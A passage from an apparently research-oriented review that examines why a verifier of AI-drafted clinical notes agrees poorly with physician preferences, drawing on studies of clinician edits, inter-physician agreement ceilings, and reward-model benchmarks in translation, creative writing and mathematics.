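Even a perfect error detector is no help if the candidates don't differ in correctness. Suppose that in a share s of visits all three drafts are equally correct, and the physician chooses on other grounds. In the remaining visits, the physician prefers the most correct draft. A perfect error detector is then right one time in three in the first group and every time in the second, so its preference score is

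1 − 2s/3

This equals 56.2% when s is about 0.66. If two thirds of the visits were like this, the clinical verifier could judge errors perfectly and still score 56.2%.

The true share is probably lower than two thirds, and other causes would have to make up the difference. False or invented information was the most common problem in these drafts, and it would be surprising if the drafts so rarely differed in this. The share could still be large, because LLaMA-Clinic wrote all three drafts from the same transcript at a temperature of 0.6, which is low enough to make them fairly similar. Drafts can also be equally correct because they share the same mistakes.

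If the drafts don't differ in correctness, physicians must choose between them by other criteria. Format was one of their stated criteria, and none of the injected errors were format errors. Studies of how clinicians edit AI drafts tell us more about these other criteria, since an edit shows what a clinician wanted to be different.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied edits to the Assessment and Plan in 30,000 visits where clinicians had used a commercial scribe. They distinguish five kinds of edit to the clinical content:

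- correcting a fact
- adding something the draft left out
- removing something true but unnecessary
- making a detail more specific or more clinical, such as "vancomycin" for "antibiotics"
- making a statement more or less certain

Other edits change only the format, order or style. A verifier trained on injected errors has learned only about wrong facts, omissions and vague wording. Its training data contains no examples of sentences that are true but unnecessary.

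To build a public dataset, Jeong and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rewrite model-written hospital summaries to match the content of what clinicians had written about the same patients. Depending on which model wrote the drafts, 15% to 17% of the edits corrected facts, 23% to 32% added information, and 24% to 27% changed how specific the text was. The drafts came from small models and covered whole hospital stays, so the proportions may differ for visit notes.

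How certain a note should sound is a preference that has little to do with errors. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with final notes in 62,811 note sections. In reworded text, clinicians introduced hedging in 4,803 sections that had none and removed it entirely from 3,135. The most common swap was "likely" to "possibly". Both words might fit what the doctor said in the visit, but a physician could still care which one goes in the record. About 90% of sections had no such edit, so the effect is small.

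Other studies differ on whether clinicians mostly cut or add. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) describes clinicians mainly as "compressors and organizers" of excess AI text. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted none. The emergency drafts were short, with a median of 168 words, which may be why doctors added to them.

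In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, residents changed 31.5% of the text of model-written summaries, but the measure of meaning changed by only 2.4%. The two percentages are on different scales, and correcting a drug dose would probably register as a tiny change in meaning. Still, the result suggests that much of the editing changed the wording rather than the meaning.

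However, some evidence suggests that clinicians do care about errors. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work by Guo and colleagues in which clinicians edited mostly to improve clinical accuracy and add specialty-specific detail. In interviews for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians with complex cases described correcting errors, restoring missing details, and rewriting to fit the norms of their field. The same group had earlier found that clinicians edit the Assessment and Plan more than any other section.

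Edits are also an imperfect guide to choices between drafts. Jeong and colleagues estimate that in more than 45% of notes, clinicians added information the model never had, such as something they saw but didn't say aloud. The estimate comes from an automatic tagger that flagged 57% of notes and one person's review of 20 notes, which confirmed 80% of the flags. With so few notes reviewed, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 33% to 52%, even if the tagger missed nothing. Such missing information is a serious obstacle in real clinics, but it can't explain the 56.2%, because the physicians in the preference test had never met the patients and worked from the same transcripts as the verifier.

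### Serious errors and trivial ones

Physicians care about what an error could do to the patient, but the verifier was trained on labels that don't distinguish a wrong drug dose from a vague sentence. A very low step score therefore means that an error is obvious, not that it is serious. An obvious but trivial mistake with a score of 0.01 divides the product of the step scores by 100, while a dangerous but less obvious dosing error with a score of 0.5 only halves it.

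One of the bad notes that Wang and colleagues print, for a patient with asthma, lists lip swelling as a separate medical problem, although the patient had said there was none. This step scores 0.042, while a sentence that misstates the patient's symptoms around a cat scores 0.0026. The sentence about the cat therefore lowers the product of the note's step scores 16 times as much as the false entry, although many physicians would probably be more concerned about the false entry.

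Most natural errors seem to be minor. According to TORTUS, 44% of the invented content and 17% of the omissions were serious enough to affect care if nobody corrected them. A verifier that penalises all errors equally will therefore often reject a note for something that a physician would overlook or quickly fix. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (2025) describes an alternative, MedVAL, which checks a text against its source and grades the risk from any errors.

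It's unclear how much of the gap this explains. If one bad step often decided a physician's choice, and that step had the lowest score, then ranking notes by their lowest step score should work well. That ranking picked the preferred note in 45.0% of visits, compared with 56.2% for ranking by the product of the step scores. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the lowest score marks the most obvious error, which may not be the most serious one.

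There is no sign that the product's penalty on long notes hurt, because the geometric mean, which has no such penalty, did slightly worse. The penalty could make the verifier reject a thorough note that physicians like, but it may have helped if the physicians wanted shorter notes. The residents who edited hospital summaries cut the model's drafts from 282 words to 237 on average.

### Ready to use, but slightly wrong

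A physician who expects to edit a note may care more about how long the editing will take than about how many errors it has. The physicians' ratings in the LLaMA-Clinic study are some evidence of this. When they rated a note's readiness for real use from 1 to 5, they were asked to imagine proofreading and editing it before filing it.

The preprint of *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* reports that LLaMA-Clinic's notes scored higher on readiness than notes written by physicians (4.1 against 4.0 for the Assessment and Plan), but slightly lower on accuracy. The researchers suggested that physicians might tolerate small factual errors in a note that needs fewer edits. The published version reports a tie in readiness for the Assessment and Plan.

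Even the lead reported in the preprint is weak evidence. With 40 visits and three raters, each group of notes has 120 ratings. If the ratings were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.8 (a guess), chance would typically produce a difference of about 0.1 between two groups' averages. The researchers chose not to run significance tests. A third set of notes, written by Gemini Pro, ranked first on accuracy, completeness and readiness, so usability and accuracy went together in that case.

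The preference labels came from physicians choosing their favourite of three LLaMA-Clinic drafts. The researchers also asked them to make small improvements to the chosen draft, such as correcting factual inaccuracies, so a draft with a mistake could win if the mistake was quick to fix. A verifier that chose another draft because it noticed the mistake would get that visit wrong on the preference test.

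Physicians may also prefer a flawed note because they don't see the flaw. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, points out that omissions are especially hard to spot, since the reader has to notice that something is absent. The clinical verifier has completeness steps to catch omissions. If it catches one that the physician missed, that also counts as a failure in the preference test.

Which draft a physician prefers may depend on how much they expect to edit it. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the median note had 9.0% of its words changed, but averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of notes exactly as the AI wrote them. A physician who changes almost nothing has good reason to want the most accurate draft, because any error is likely to stay in the record, while one who rewrites most of the note can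 reasonably choose the draft that is easiest to work with.

### Three notes for one visit

A verifier can identify errors perfectly and still choose the worst note. In an invented example, it chooses among three drafts for the neck-pain visit, where the doctor also recommended rest and ice.

- **Note A** packs everything into three long sentences under one heading. Every detail is present and correct, but the physician would have to break up the text to make the orders easy to find.
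- **Note B** has ten short, correct sentences in the order of the conversation. The physician would have to move a few of them.
- **Note C** has ten short sentences in the order the physician likes, with the assessment first and then one order per line. It says to apply ice "for 20 minutes", although the doctor didn't mention a duration. The physician would have to delete three words.

Suppose the verifier gives every correct step a score of 0.98 and every incorrect step a score of 0.02. Each note has four steps besides its sentences: the heading, two completeness steps and the end-of-note step. In Note C, both the sentence about ice and the end-of-note step should score low.

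| Note | Steps | Incorrect steps | Product of scores | Editing time | Physician's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 0.87 | 2 minutes | Third |
| B | 14 | 0 | 0.75 | 40 seconds | Second |
| C | 14 | 2 | 0.0003 | 5 seconds | First |

The verifier judges every step correctly and would get a perfect score on an error test made from notes like these, but it picks Note A, which the physician likes least. The filter from the reader study doesn't help, because it removes only Note C.

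Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. With the geometric mean, Notes A and B tie at 0.98, so the choice between them is random, and Note C still comes last. Grading errors by their consequences could bring Note C's score close to the others, because its invented duration for an ice pack is harmless. But if that error lowers the score at all, Note C still loses to both error-free notes unless the score also gives some credit for how little editing a note needs.

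The physician's ranking also depends on the error. If Note C instead listed ten times the prescribed dose of a muscle relaxant, a physician who noticed would probably prefer Note B, but the verifier would still pick Note A.

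## How far do physicians agree with one another?

The physician in the invented example likes Note C best, but a colleague might prefer Note B, and no verifier can match both. The agreement ceiling is the highest accuracy any verifier can reach on labels from experts who disagree. A preference score of 56.2% is hard to interpret without knowing that ceiling.

### How disagreement limits the score

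Suppose 60% of physicians prefer the first of three notes, 25% prefer the second and 15% prefer the third, and one physician chosen at random supplies the label. The best a verifier can do is pick the first note, which matches the label 60% of the time. Two physicians who choose independently pick the same note with probability

0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445

If the split is 90%, 5% and 5% instead, two physicians agree 81.5% of the time and the ceiling is 90%.

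With the 60/25/15 split, a score of 56.2% is 86% of the way from random choice (one in three) to the ceiling, so a better verifier could raise it very little. With the 90/5/5 split, the same score is only 40% of the way.

A verifier can also predict a physician's choice better than another physician can. With the 60/25/15 split, a second physician matches the first only 44.5% of the time, because physicians follow their own tastes while the verifier can always pick the most popular note. So the rate at which physicians agree isn't itself the ceiling, but it does set limits on it. If two physicians agree on a share A of visits with three notes each, the ceiling is at least A and at most

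(1 + √(6A − 2)) / 3

| Two physicians agree | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% |
| 70% | 70% | 83% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |

The ceiling on a verifier's accuracy is lowest when physicians are unanimous on some visits and evenly split on the rest. It is highest when every visit has a favorite with the same level of support and the remaining votes divide evenly among the other options. A verifier can have a true accuracy of 56.2% only if two physicians agree on at least 41% of visits.

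If two labellers choosing between two outputs agree at rate A, the best possible accuracy at predicting a labeller's choice is at most (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed on 66.9% of pairs of news summaries, so the best possible accuracy there is between 66.9% and 79%. Their reward model's accuracy of 66.5% could therefore be up to 13 points below the best possible.

### Who labelled the preference test?

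Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the three internists who supplied the preference labels judged each visit, or how often they agreed. The instructions asked the physicians to consider which note would be most or least helpful to them personally, so their choices could reflect individual taste.

The ceiling depends on how many physicians label each visit. If three do and the majority decides, with a random pick when all three choose different notes, the ceiling rises from 60% to 69% for the 60/25/15 split and from 90% to 98% for the 90/5/5 split. With very many physicians, the most popular note would almost always win and the ceiling would approach 100%.

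Wang and colleagues reported majority votes for the later reader study but not how often the physicians agreed. We therefore have to look at physician agreement on other tasks, which depends heavily on what the physicians are asked to do.

### Ratings, yes-or-no judgements and choices

The LLaMA-Clinic paper reports agreement of 0.80 to 0.83 among the 1-to-5 ratings that three other physicians gave. These values are Gwet's AC2, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

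These high figures are only weak evidence that the physicians would choose the same note. The version of AC2 that Wang and colleagues used counts a one-point difference on a five-point scale as 94% agreement. If three physicians rate three notes, and each gives a 5 to a different note and a 4 to the other two, AC2 is 0.93 even though each physician has a different favorite.

Agreement on ratings isn't always high, either. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers by five language models were correct, and pairs of physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of them. Some of this agreement is due to chance, especially for the two models that were right only about one time in seven. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

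kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement on correctness among the ten panel members was fairly good, averaging 0.61. When they rated the difficulty of the questions, agreement was poor, at 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure.

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) used physicians' agreement with one another on scores as a baseline for eight language models. On one set of diagnostic cases, physicians agreed with one another 74% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians equally often, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 did so 28% to 30% of the time. None of the eight models matched the physicians' level of agreement on all five tasks.

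The largest set of yes-or-no judgements comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions. Physicians judged whether an answer met a given criterion, such as asking for missing information. OpenAI put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer judged against one criterion.

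That leaves 77.5% of cases with full agreement, which is above the published range. The difference probably comes from how agreement is counted. Physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on 65% of cases by chance, and kappa is only about 0.36. Most cases had two graders, and when one said a criterion was not met, the other agreed only about half the time. The macro F1 score, which gives yes and no equal weight, is about 0.68 for these figures. Borgohain and Mariathas report macro F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.73 across HealthBench's themes, which is close to the published range for agreement.

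Physicians can agree closely on yes-or-no criteria and still disagree about which output is best. For example, they might all judge that three notes meet every criterion but prefer different notes.

Choosing between clinical actions is closer to the preference test. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians each chose one clinical action for each of 50 cases. The most similar pair of physicians agreed on 82% of cases and the least similar on 38%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.24. The cases were meant to reveal differences in values, so agreement may be higher on ordinary decisions.

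The same experiment included 12 language models, which agreed with one another on 60% to 92% of cases but with physicians on only 28% to 76%. Several model-based verifiers selecting the same note is therefore weak evidence that physicians would select it.

Ties can also make agreement look worse than it is. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients for realism in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, called 22 a tie, mostly in scenarios outside that specialty. Kappa was −0.06, even though the physicians often agreed. Most of their choices favored the same simulator, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa. Agreement was much higher in the 19 scenarios where the gastroenterologist chose a simulator. The preference test had no option for a tie, so some of its labels may be nearly random.

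Physicians also differ in what they include when they write an answer themselves. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark in which medical experts wrote 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 cases. Other physicians answered 285 of the cases, and independent physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.2 criteria, or 34%.

This is only indirect evidence of disagreement. A physician who leaves something out may still think it belongs in a good answer, and few people would cover 30 points without seeing the list. Most of the physicians who wrote or graded these answers were residents, who are still in training. Zheng and colleagues had removed cases on which language models did well, which probably made the remaining ones harder. But the result suggests that a checklist written by one group of physicians can include much more than another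 group would write.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation in HealthBench's yes-or-no labels into three parts. Differences between criteria account for 15.8%, and differences in individual physicians' strictness account for 2.4%. They describe the remaining 81.8% as specific to the case.

The 81.8% combines disagreement between physicians with real differences between answers, such as one answer meeting a criterion that another fails, because the statistical model has no separate term for the case. Two physicians judging the same case differ about 22% of the time, which contributes a variance of 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. By this rough calculation, disagreement accounts for about 61% of the variation, and at least 20 of the 81.8 percentage points must come from real differences between answers.

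Removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement. Answer length and the wording of the criteria were also poor predictors of where physicians would disagree.

The quality of the answer explained some of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed in only 1.9% of cases when nearly all the judgements were favorable, and in 38.5% when fewer than half were. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones. Part of this pattern is automatic, because when two physicians disagree on a case, exactly half of its judgements are favorable. When Borgohain and Mariathas estimated quality without using the judgements from the case itself, the estimate explained only 3% of the variation in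 disagreement.

Missing information also mattered. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the question left out information, but no more often when medicine had no clear answer. Missing information explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

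In the preference test, the physicians had the whole conversation, but their instructions didn't specify who would read the note or how long it should be. If missing context has the same effect here, specifying both might be an easy way to raise agreement.

### Noise to average out, or different needs?

Physicians disagree with one another partly because each is inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline category, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Nobody in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so its data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from this inconsistency.

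If disagreement is noise, more labels per visit give a better estimate of which note most physicians would choose. This improves the test, but it doesn't make a given physician more likely to like the selected note. With the 60/25/15 split, even a verifier that always picks the most popular note will pick one that four in ten physicians would not have chosen.

Physicians can also disagree because they belong to groups with different needs. Suppose half the physicians are internists and half work in emergency medicine. The table compares two explanations for the same overall level of agreement. In the first row, every physician picks the three notes with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. In the second, internists pick them with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and emergency physicians with 10%, 20% and 70%.

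| Source of disagreement | Agreement within a specialty | Agreement between specialties | Ceiling with one verifier | Ceiling with a verifier for each specialty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 36% | 36% | 40% | 40% |
| Different needs | 54% | 18% | 40% | 70% |

Both rows have an overall agreement of 36% and the same ceiling for a single verifier. Separate verifiers for each specialty help only if the specialties want different notes. Comparing agreement within specialties to agreement between them can show whether they do, which the overall figure can't.

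Some evidence suggests that specialties need different things from clinical notes. Wang and colleagues also collected preferences from specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology and in emergency medicine, who often disagreed with the internists. The specialties differed over whether the note was for other physicians or for patients, and whether it should be short or comprehensive. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the specialties disagreed or how often physicians within each specialty agreed. The reader study's results come only from internists, so they don't reflect these differences.

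Physicians' preferences may also vary with seniority. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors compared answers by AMIE, Google's medical AI system, with answers by human ophthalmologists, without knowing which was which. One consultant, one fellow and one resident judged each of the 100 cases. Consultants preferred the AI's answer in 36% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and residents in 67%.

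With 100 comparisons per grade, the 31-point gap between consultants and residents is unlikely to be due to chance variation between cases. But each grade had only three doctors, so the gap could reflect the tastes of a few individuals rather than their seniority. The comparisons were also between an AI and a person, whereas a verifier usually chooses among drafts by one model, which differ less.

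HealthBench gives a rough idea of how much disagreement comes from consistent differences between physicians. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for each physician being stricter on some criteria than on others, this explained about half of the 15.8% of variation they had attributed to the criteria. Together with general strictness, these differences make up about 10% of all variation, or roughly a sixth of the disagreement. The rest could come from inconsistency or from good reasons to differ on particular cases. Consistent differences may be larger for notes, because HealthBench's physicians applied criteria that others had written, while the physicians in the preference test could follow their own tastes.

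Each separate verifier needs its own labels. The LLaMA-Clinic project collected preferences on 147 conversations, covering two sections of the note in two rounds of labelling. If one physician made each choice, that is 588 choices, and labelling still took more time than any other step. Splitting 588 choices among several specialties would leave each specialty far short of the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do clearly better than chance.

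A wrong drug dose is an error whether the reader is an internist or an emergency physician. A design might therefore save resources by using the same error detector for everyone and learning only preferences about length, audience and format separately for different physicians.

Keeping errors separate from preferences would be sensible even if physicians agreed perfectly, because they could all prefer an unsafe answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices that more than 736 clinicians made between pairs of AI answers to clinical questions. The clinicians also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. These ratings explained slightly less of their preferences than length, clarity and completeness did. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 5.0% for DeepSeek-Chat,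 which ranked third. The models didn't all answer the same questions, so this isn't a fair ranking of their safety. But it does show that more preference labels, or more consistent ones, won't necessarily produce a verifier that selects safe answers.

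## Does the same gap appear in other generation tasks?

Wang and colleagues' reader study compared only three pairs of verifiers on one kind of text. Other groups have measured both a verifier's test accuracy and the quality of the outputs it selects, for general questions, translation, creative writing and mathematics.

These studies can show whether the verifier with the higher test score also selects better outputs. Some also show whether a verifier is as accurate on the candidates it chooses from in use as it is on the test. These are separate questions, because a test might rank verifiers in the right order even if all of them are much less accurate in use.

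### Benchmarks for general-purpose verifiers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a test can predict selection quality. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and three other skills. For most prompts, the verifier must pick the one good answer out of four, so a random choice is right 25% of the time.

They then used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven other benchmarks. Six of these use answer keys or software checks to grade responses, and the seventh uses a language model. Across the reward models, the correlation between test score and selection quality was 0.87.

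That figure depends partly on how much the reward models differed. Malik and colleagues report both scores for 17 models, including three they deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The correlation is 0.92 across all 17 but only 0.66 without those three, so the test predicts selection performance less well among reasonably good verifiers. One model scored 65.6% on the test, but its selections averaged 49.2 points, slightly below the 49.8 of a reversed-preference model that scored 42.0% on the test. The first model was trained only on a dataset that mainly improves safety and staying on topic, which the seven selection benchmarks hardly measure.

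How much a verifier can help also depends on the generator. Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak one, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that the verifier had little to choose between. Physicians rated about nine in ten of LLaMA-Clinic's notes acceptable, so a verifier selecting among clinical notes may have a similar problem.

Some of the wrong answers in the factual part of the benchmark came from models told to make subtle mistakes, and others were ordinary wrong answers. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were ordinary ones. This fits the earlier finding on news summaries, where detectors trained on synthetic errors did poorly on real ones. It also suggests that the clinical error test is easier than finding the mistakes in ordinary drafts.

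### When each user wants something different

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can predict what a particular user wants. They took 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points the user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered those points and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer at least 4.5 out of 5 on average for factual accuracy. For covering the user's points, they gave the first kind an average of about 4.9 and the second about 1.5.

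Ma and colleagues then used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling, and another language model judged the selected answers against each user's list. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for each of two older benchmarks of personal preference. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts the quality of selected answers much better.

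Six verifiers are too few to support that conclusion. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so 0.26 and 0.09 are both consistent with no relationship. Leaving out a single verifier raises the 0.26 to 0.70. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy figure has a narrow confidence interval because it comes from about a thousand pairs per subject area, but those intervals don't measure how much the correlation would change with six different verifiers.

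InternLM2 1.8B accounts for this difference. It had the lowest test accuracy of the six verifiers, averaging 54% when guessing would give 50%, but its selections were the second best. They scored 0.219 on average, compared with 0.226 for the best verifier's selections and 0.136 without selection.

A likely explanation is that the test and the selection task used very different answers. Both answers in each test pair came from a strong model and were generally good, so they differed only in how well they matched the user's wishes. The candidates in the selection task came from a model with half a billion parameters, and many were probably bad by anyone's standard. A verifier that can't predict a user's wishes can still avoid the worst candidates.

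The results for one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, show that a single test score can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. It topped the *RewardBench 2* leaderboard with 84.1%. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, it had the second-highest test accuracy of the six reward models, but its selections ranked fifth. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) tested it on detailed requirements for pieces of writing. On the hardest measure for most models, it scored 32.9, compared with 78.0 for a smaller reward model trained for the task and 79.4 for human annotators.

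A benchmark designed for a particular use can predict selection quality better than a general one. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built CARB, a test with 8,576 prompts about ten cultures. For each prompt, the verifier has to pick the answer that suits the culture from four options. They then used 20 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on three benchmarks of cultural knowledge, one with an answer key and two with GPT-4o as the judge. The models' selection quality had a strong rank correlation with their CARB scores, but only a weak one with their scores on a general benchmark translated into many languages.

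The wrong answers in CARB were also made on purpose, by giving language models reference material that didn't match the question. So a test with artificial mistakes can still predict selection quality, at least if the mistakes are the kind that matter in use. However, GPT-4o also helped write and check the test, so some of the agreement may reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

### Translation and the problem with model judges

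Research on translation gives a specific reason to distrust results judged by a model. Translation systems can generate many translations of a sentence and use a quality metric, which is a trained neural network, to choose one. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the metric to compare each candidate with the others and keeps the one that agrees best with them on average. A simpler method, quality estimation, is best-of-N sampling, since it scores each candidate against the original sentence and keeps the one with the highest score.

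*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores for the selected translations with human ratings. As expected, the metric used to select the translations overrated them, but other neural metrics did too.

A second metric is therefore not an independent check. If two metrics share some errors, a translation selected because the first overrates it will tend to be overrated by the second too. The same could happen whenever one language model judges another's selections, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment and two of the three cultural benchmarks.

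Kovacs and colleagues note that selecting with a metric has still outperformed the usual ways of generating a single translation. In their human evaluations, selecting with a group of metrics worked better than selecting with one, presumably because a translation is less likely to benefit from mistakes in all of them at once.

Translation researchers also have experts grade errors by seriousness. For *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), an early study of selection with neural metrics, nine professional translators marked the errors in translations between English and German. A major error counted five points, a minor error one, and a minor punctuation error a tenth. On this scale, a translation with four minor errors is better than one with a single major error. The labels for the clinical verifier do not show how serious an error is.

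### Paragraphs judged by professional writers

The closest parallel to the clinical study is *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* by Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025). They trained a verifier for writing quality on paragraphs by language models and professional writers' edited versions of them, then tested it on five sets of pairs.

| What the verifier had to choose between | Who decided which was better | Accuracy |
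|---|---|---|
| Human writing and AI writing | Experts | 99.8% |
| Longer stories, by people or AI | Experts | 80.6% |
| AI paragraphs and edited versions of them | Experts | 72.6% |
| Two passages by skilled human writers | Experts | 67.3% |
| Two AI responses | Members of the public | 51.0% |

As with the clinical verifier, accuracy ranges from almost perfect to little better than chance, depending on the pairs. A high score on the first row doesn't require judging quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, got 100% on those pairs but was close to chance on pairs where telling human from AI text was no help. The clinical verifier could have had a similar advantage on the error test if it recognised sentences that Gemini had written.

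For the selection experiment, GPT-4o and a Llama model wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models trained to edit then produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the verifier picked the best. For each text, three of nine professional writers ranked three versions: the first draft, a randomly chosen revision and the verifier's choice.

The verifier's choice had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. The random revision was only slightly better than the draft, so most of the improvement came from selection. Wang and colleagues' reader study didn't compare the selected note with an unselected one, so it couldn't measure how much selection helped.

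Chakrabarty and colleagues drew the random revision only from those that the verifier scored at least as high as the original draft. If the verifier is any good, this filtering made the random revisions better, so the true benefit of selection is probably a little larger than the ranks suggest.

Overall, the experts agreed with the verifier's order in 66% of comparisons. This is a little below the verifier's 72.6% accuracy on edited AI paragraphs, the most similar of the five test sets, and far below its 99.8% accuracy on human and AI writing.

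Agreement also depended on how far apart the paragraphs' scores were on the verifier's 1-to-10 scale. An individual expert preferred the higher-scoring version only 55% of the time when the two differed by half a point or less, compared with 80% when they differed by more than three points. In a separate test, each edit by a professional raised the median score by about 0.2 points, so half a point corresponds to two or three edits. The top few candidates in a large set will often be within half a point of each other, where the verifier can barely predict which one an individual expert will prefer.

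### Stories judged by ordinary readers

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) found a much larger drop in *LitBench*. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction from prompts and readers vote for the stories they like. The best model picked the story with more votes in 78% of 2,480 test pairs. The more popular story was longer in 65% of the original pairs, so a verifier could have scored well by preferring long stories. Fein and colleagues balanced the pairs for length to prevent this.

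Fein and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 online workers to compare the story the verifier scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The workers chose the highest-scored story 57% of the time and the lowest-scored 41%. Fein and colleagues take this to confirm that the verifier works on new stories. It did beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose choices were no better than chance.

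But 57% is very low for a comparison between the highest-scored and lowest-scored of 64 stories. In the normal model from earlier, a pairwise accuracy of 78% corresponds to a correlation of 0.77 between score and quality. These two stories would then differ by 3.6 standard deviations of quality, and the highest-scored one would be better more than 99.9% of the time. The workers' choices, excluding ties, imply a correlation of only about 0.06. With that correlation, the verifier would agree with a reader on about 52% of random pairs of these stories.

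Several things changed between the test and the selection experiment:

- **The readers.** Reddit users supplied the test labels, while paid workers judged the selections.
- **The number of readers.** Votes on Reddit combine the tastes of many people, but each worker's choice reflects only one.
- **The stories.** People wrote the test stories, and two language models wrote the candidates.

Similarity among the candidates is a more likely cause of the drop than differences in individual taste, which can't plausibly explain all of it. If the verifier still had a correlation of 0.77 with the quality that readers agree on, their personal tastes would have to vary about 12 times as much as that shared quality. Sixty-four stories by two related models, all from one prompt, probably differ much less than stories by different people do, which leaves the verifier little real difference to find. Drafts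 of one clinical note by one model probably have the same problem.

Fein and colleagues also read 50 of the test pairs to see what made stories win or lose. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, and many losing ones felt dry or were hard to follow. Some losing stories had grammatical errors or an incoherent plot, but most did not. A verifier that only checked for errors would therefore have predicted these readers' preferences poorly.

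### Right answers with wrong steps

In mathematics, the mismatch can be reversed, with a verifier that selects well but is bad at finding errors. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured both abilities in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. To test selection, they had each verifier choose among eight solutions by the same language model to each problem from seven benchmarks, then checked the chosen solution against an answer key. To test error-finding, they used ProcessBench, where the verifier has to locate the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones.

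They trained process reward models with three kinds of step labels. For the cheapest kind, a language model continued the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. The other two kinds came from a language model that judged each step directly and from people.

| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Selection (best of 8) | Error-finding |
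|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two orders are opposite. But the selection scores are within one percentage point of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance. None of the three verifiers did better than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. A perfect selector would have scored 74.7%.

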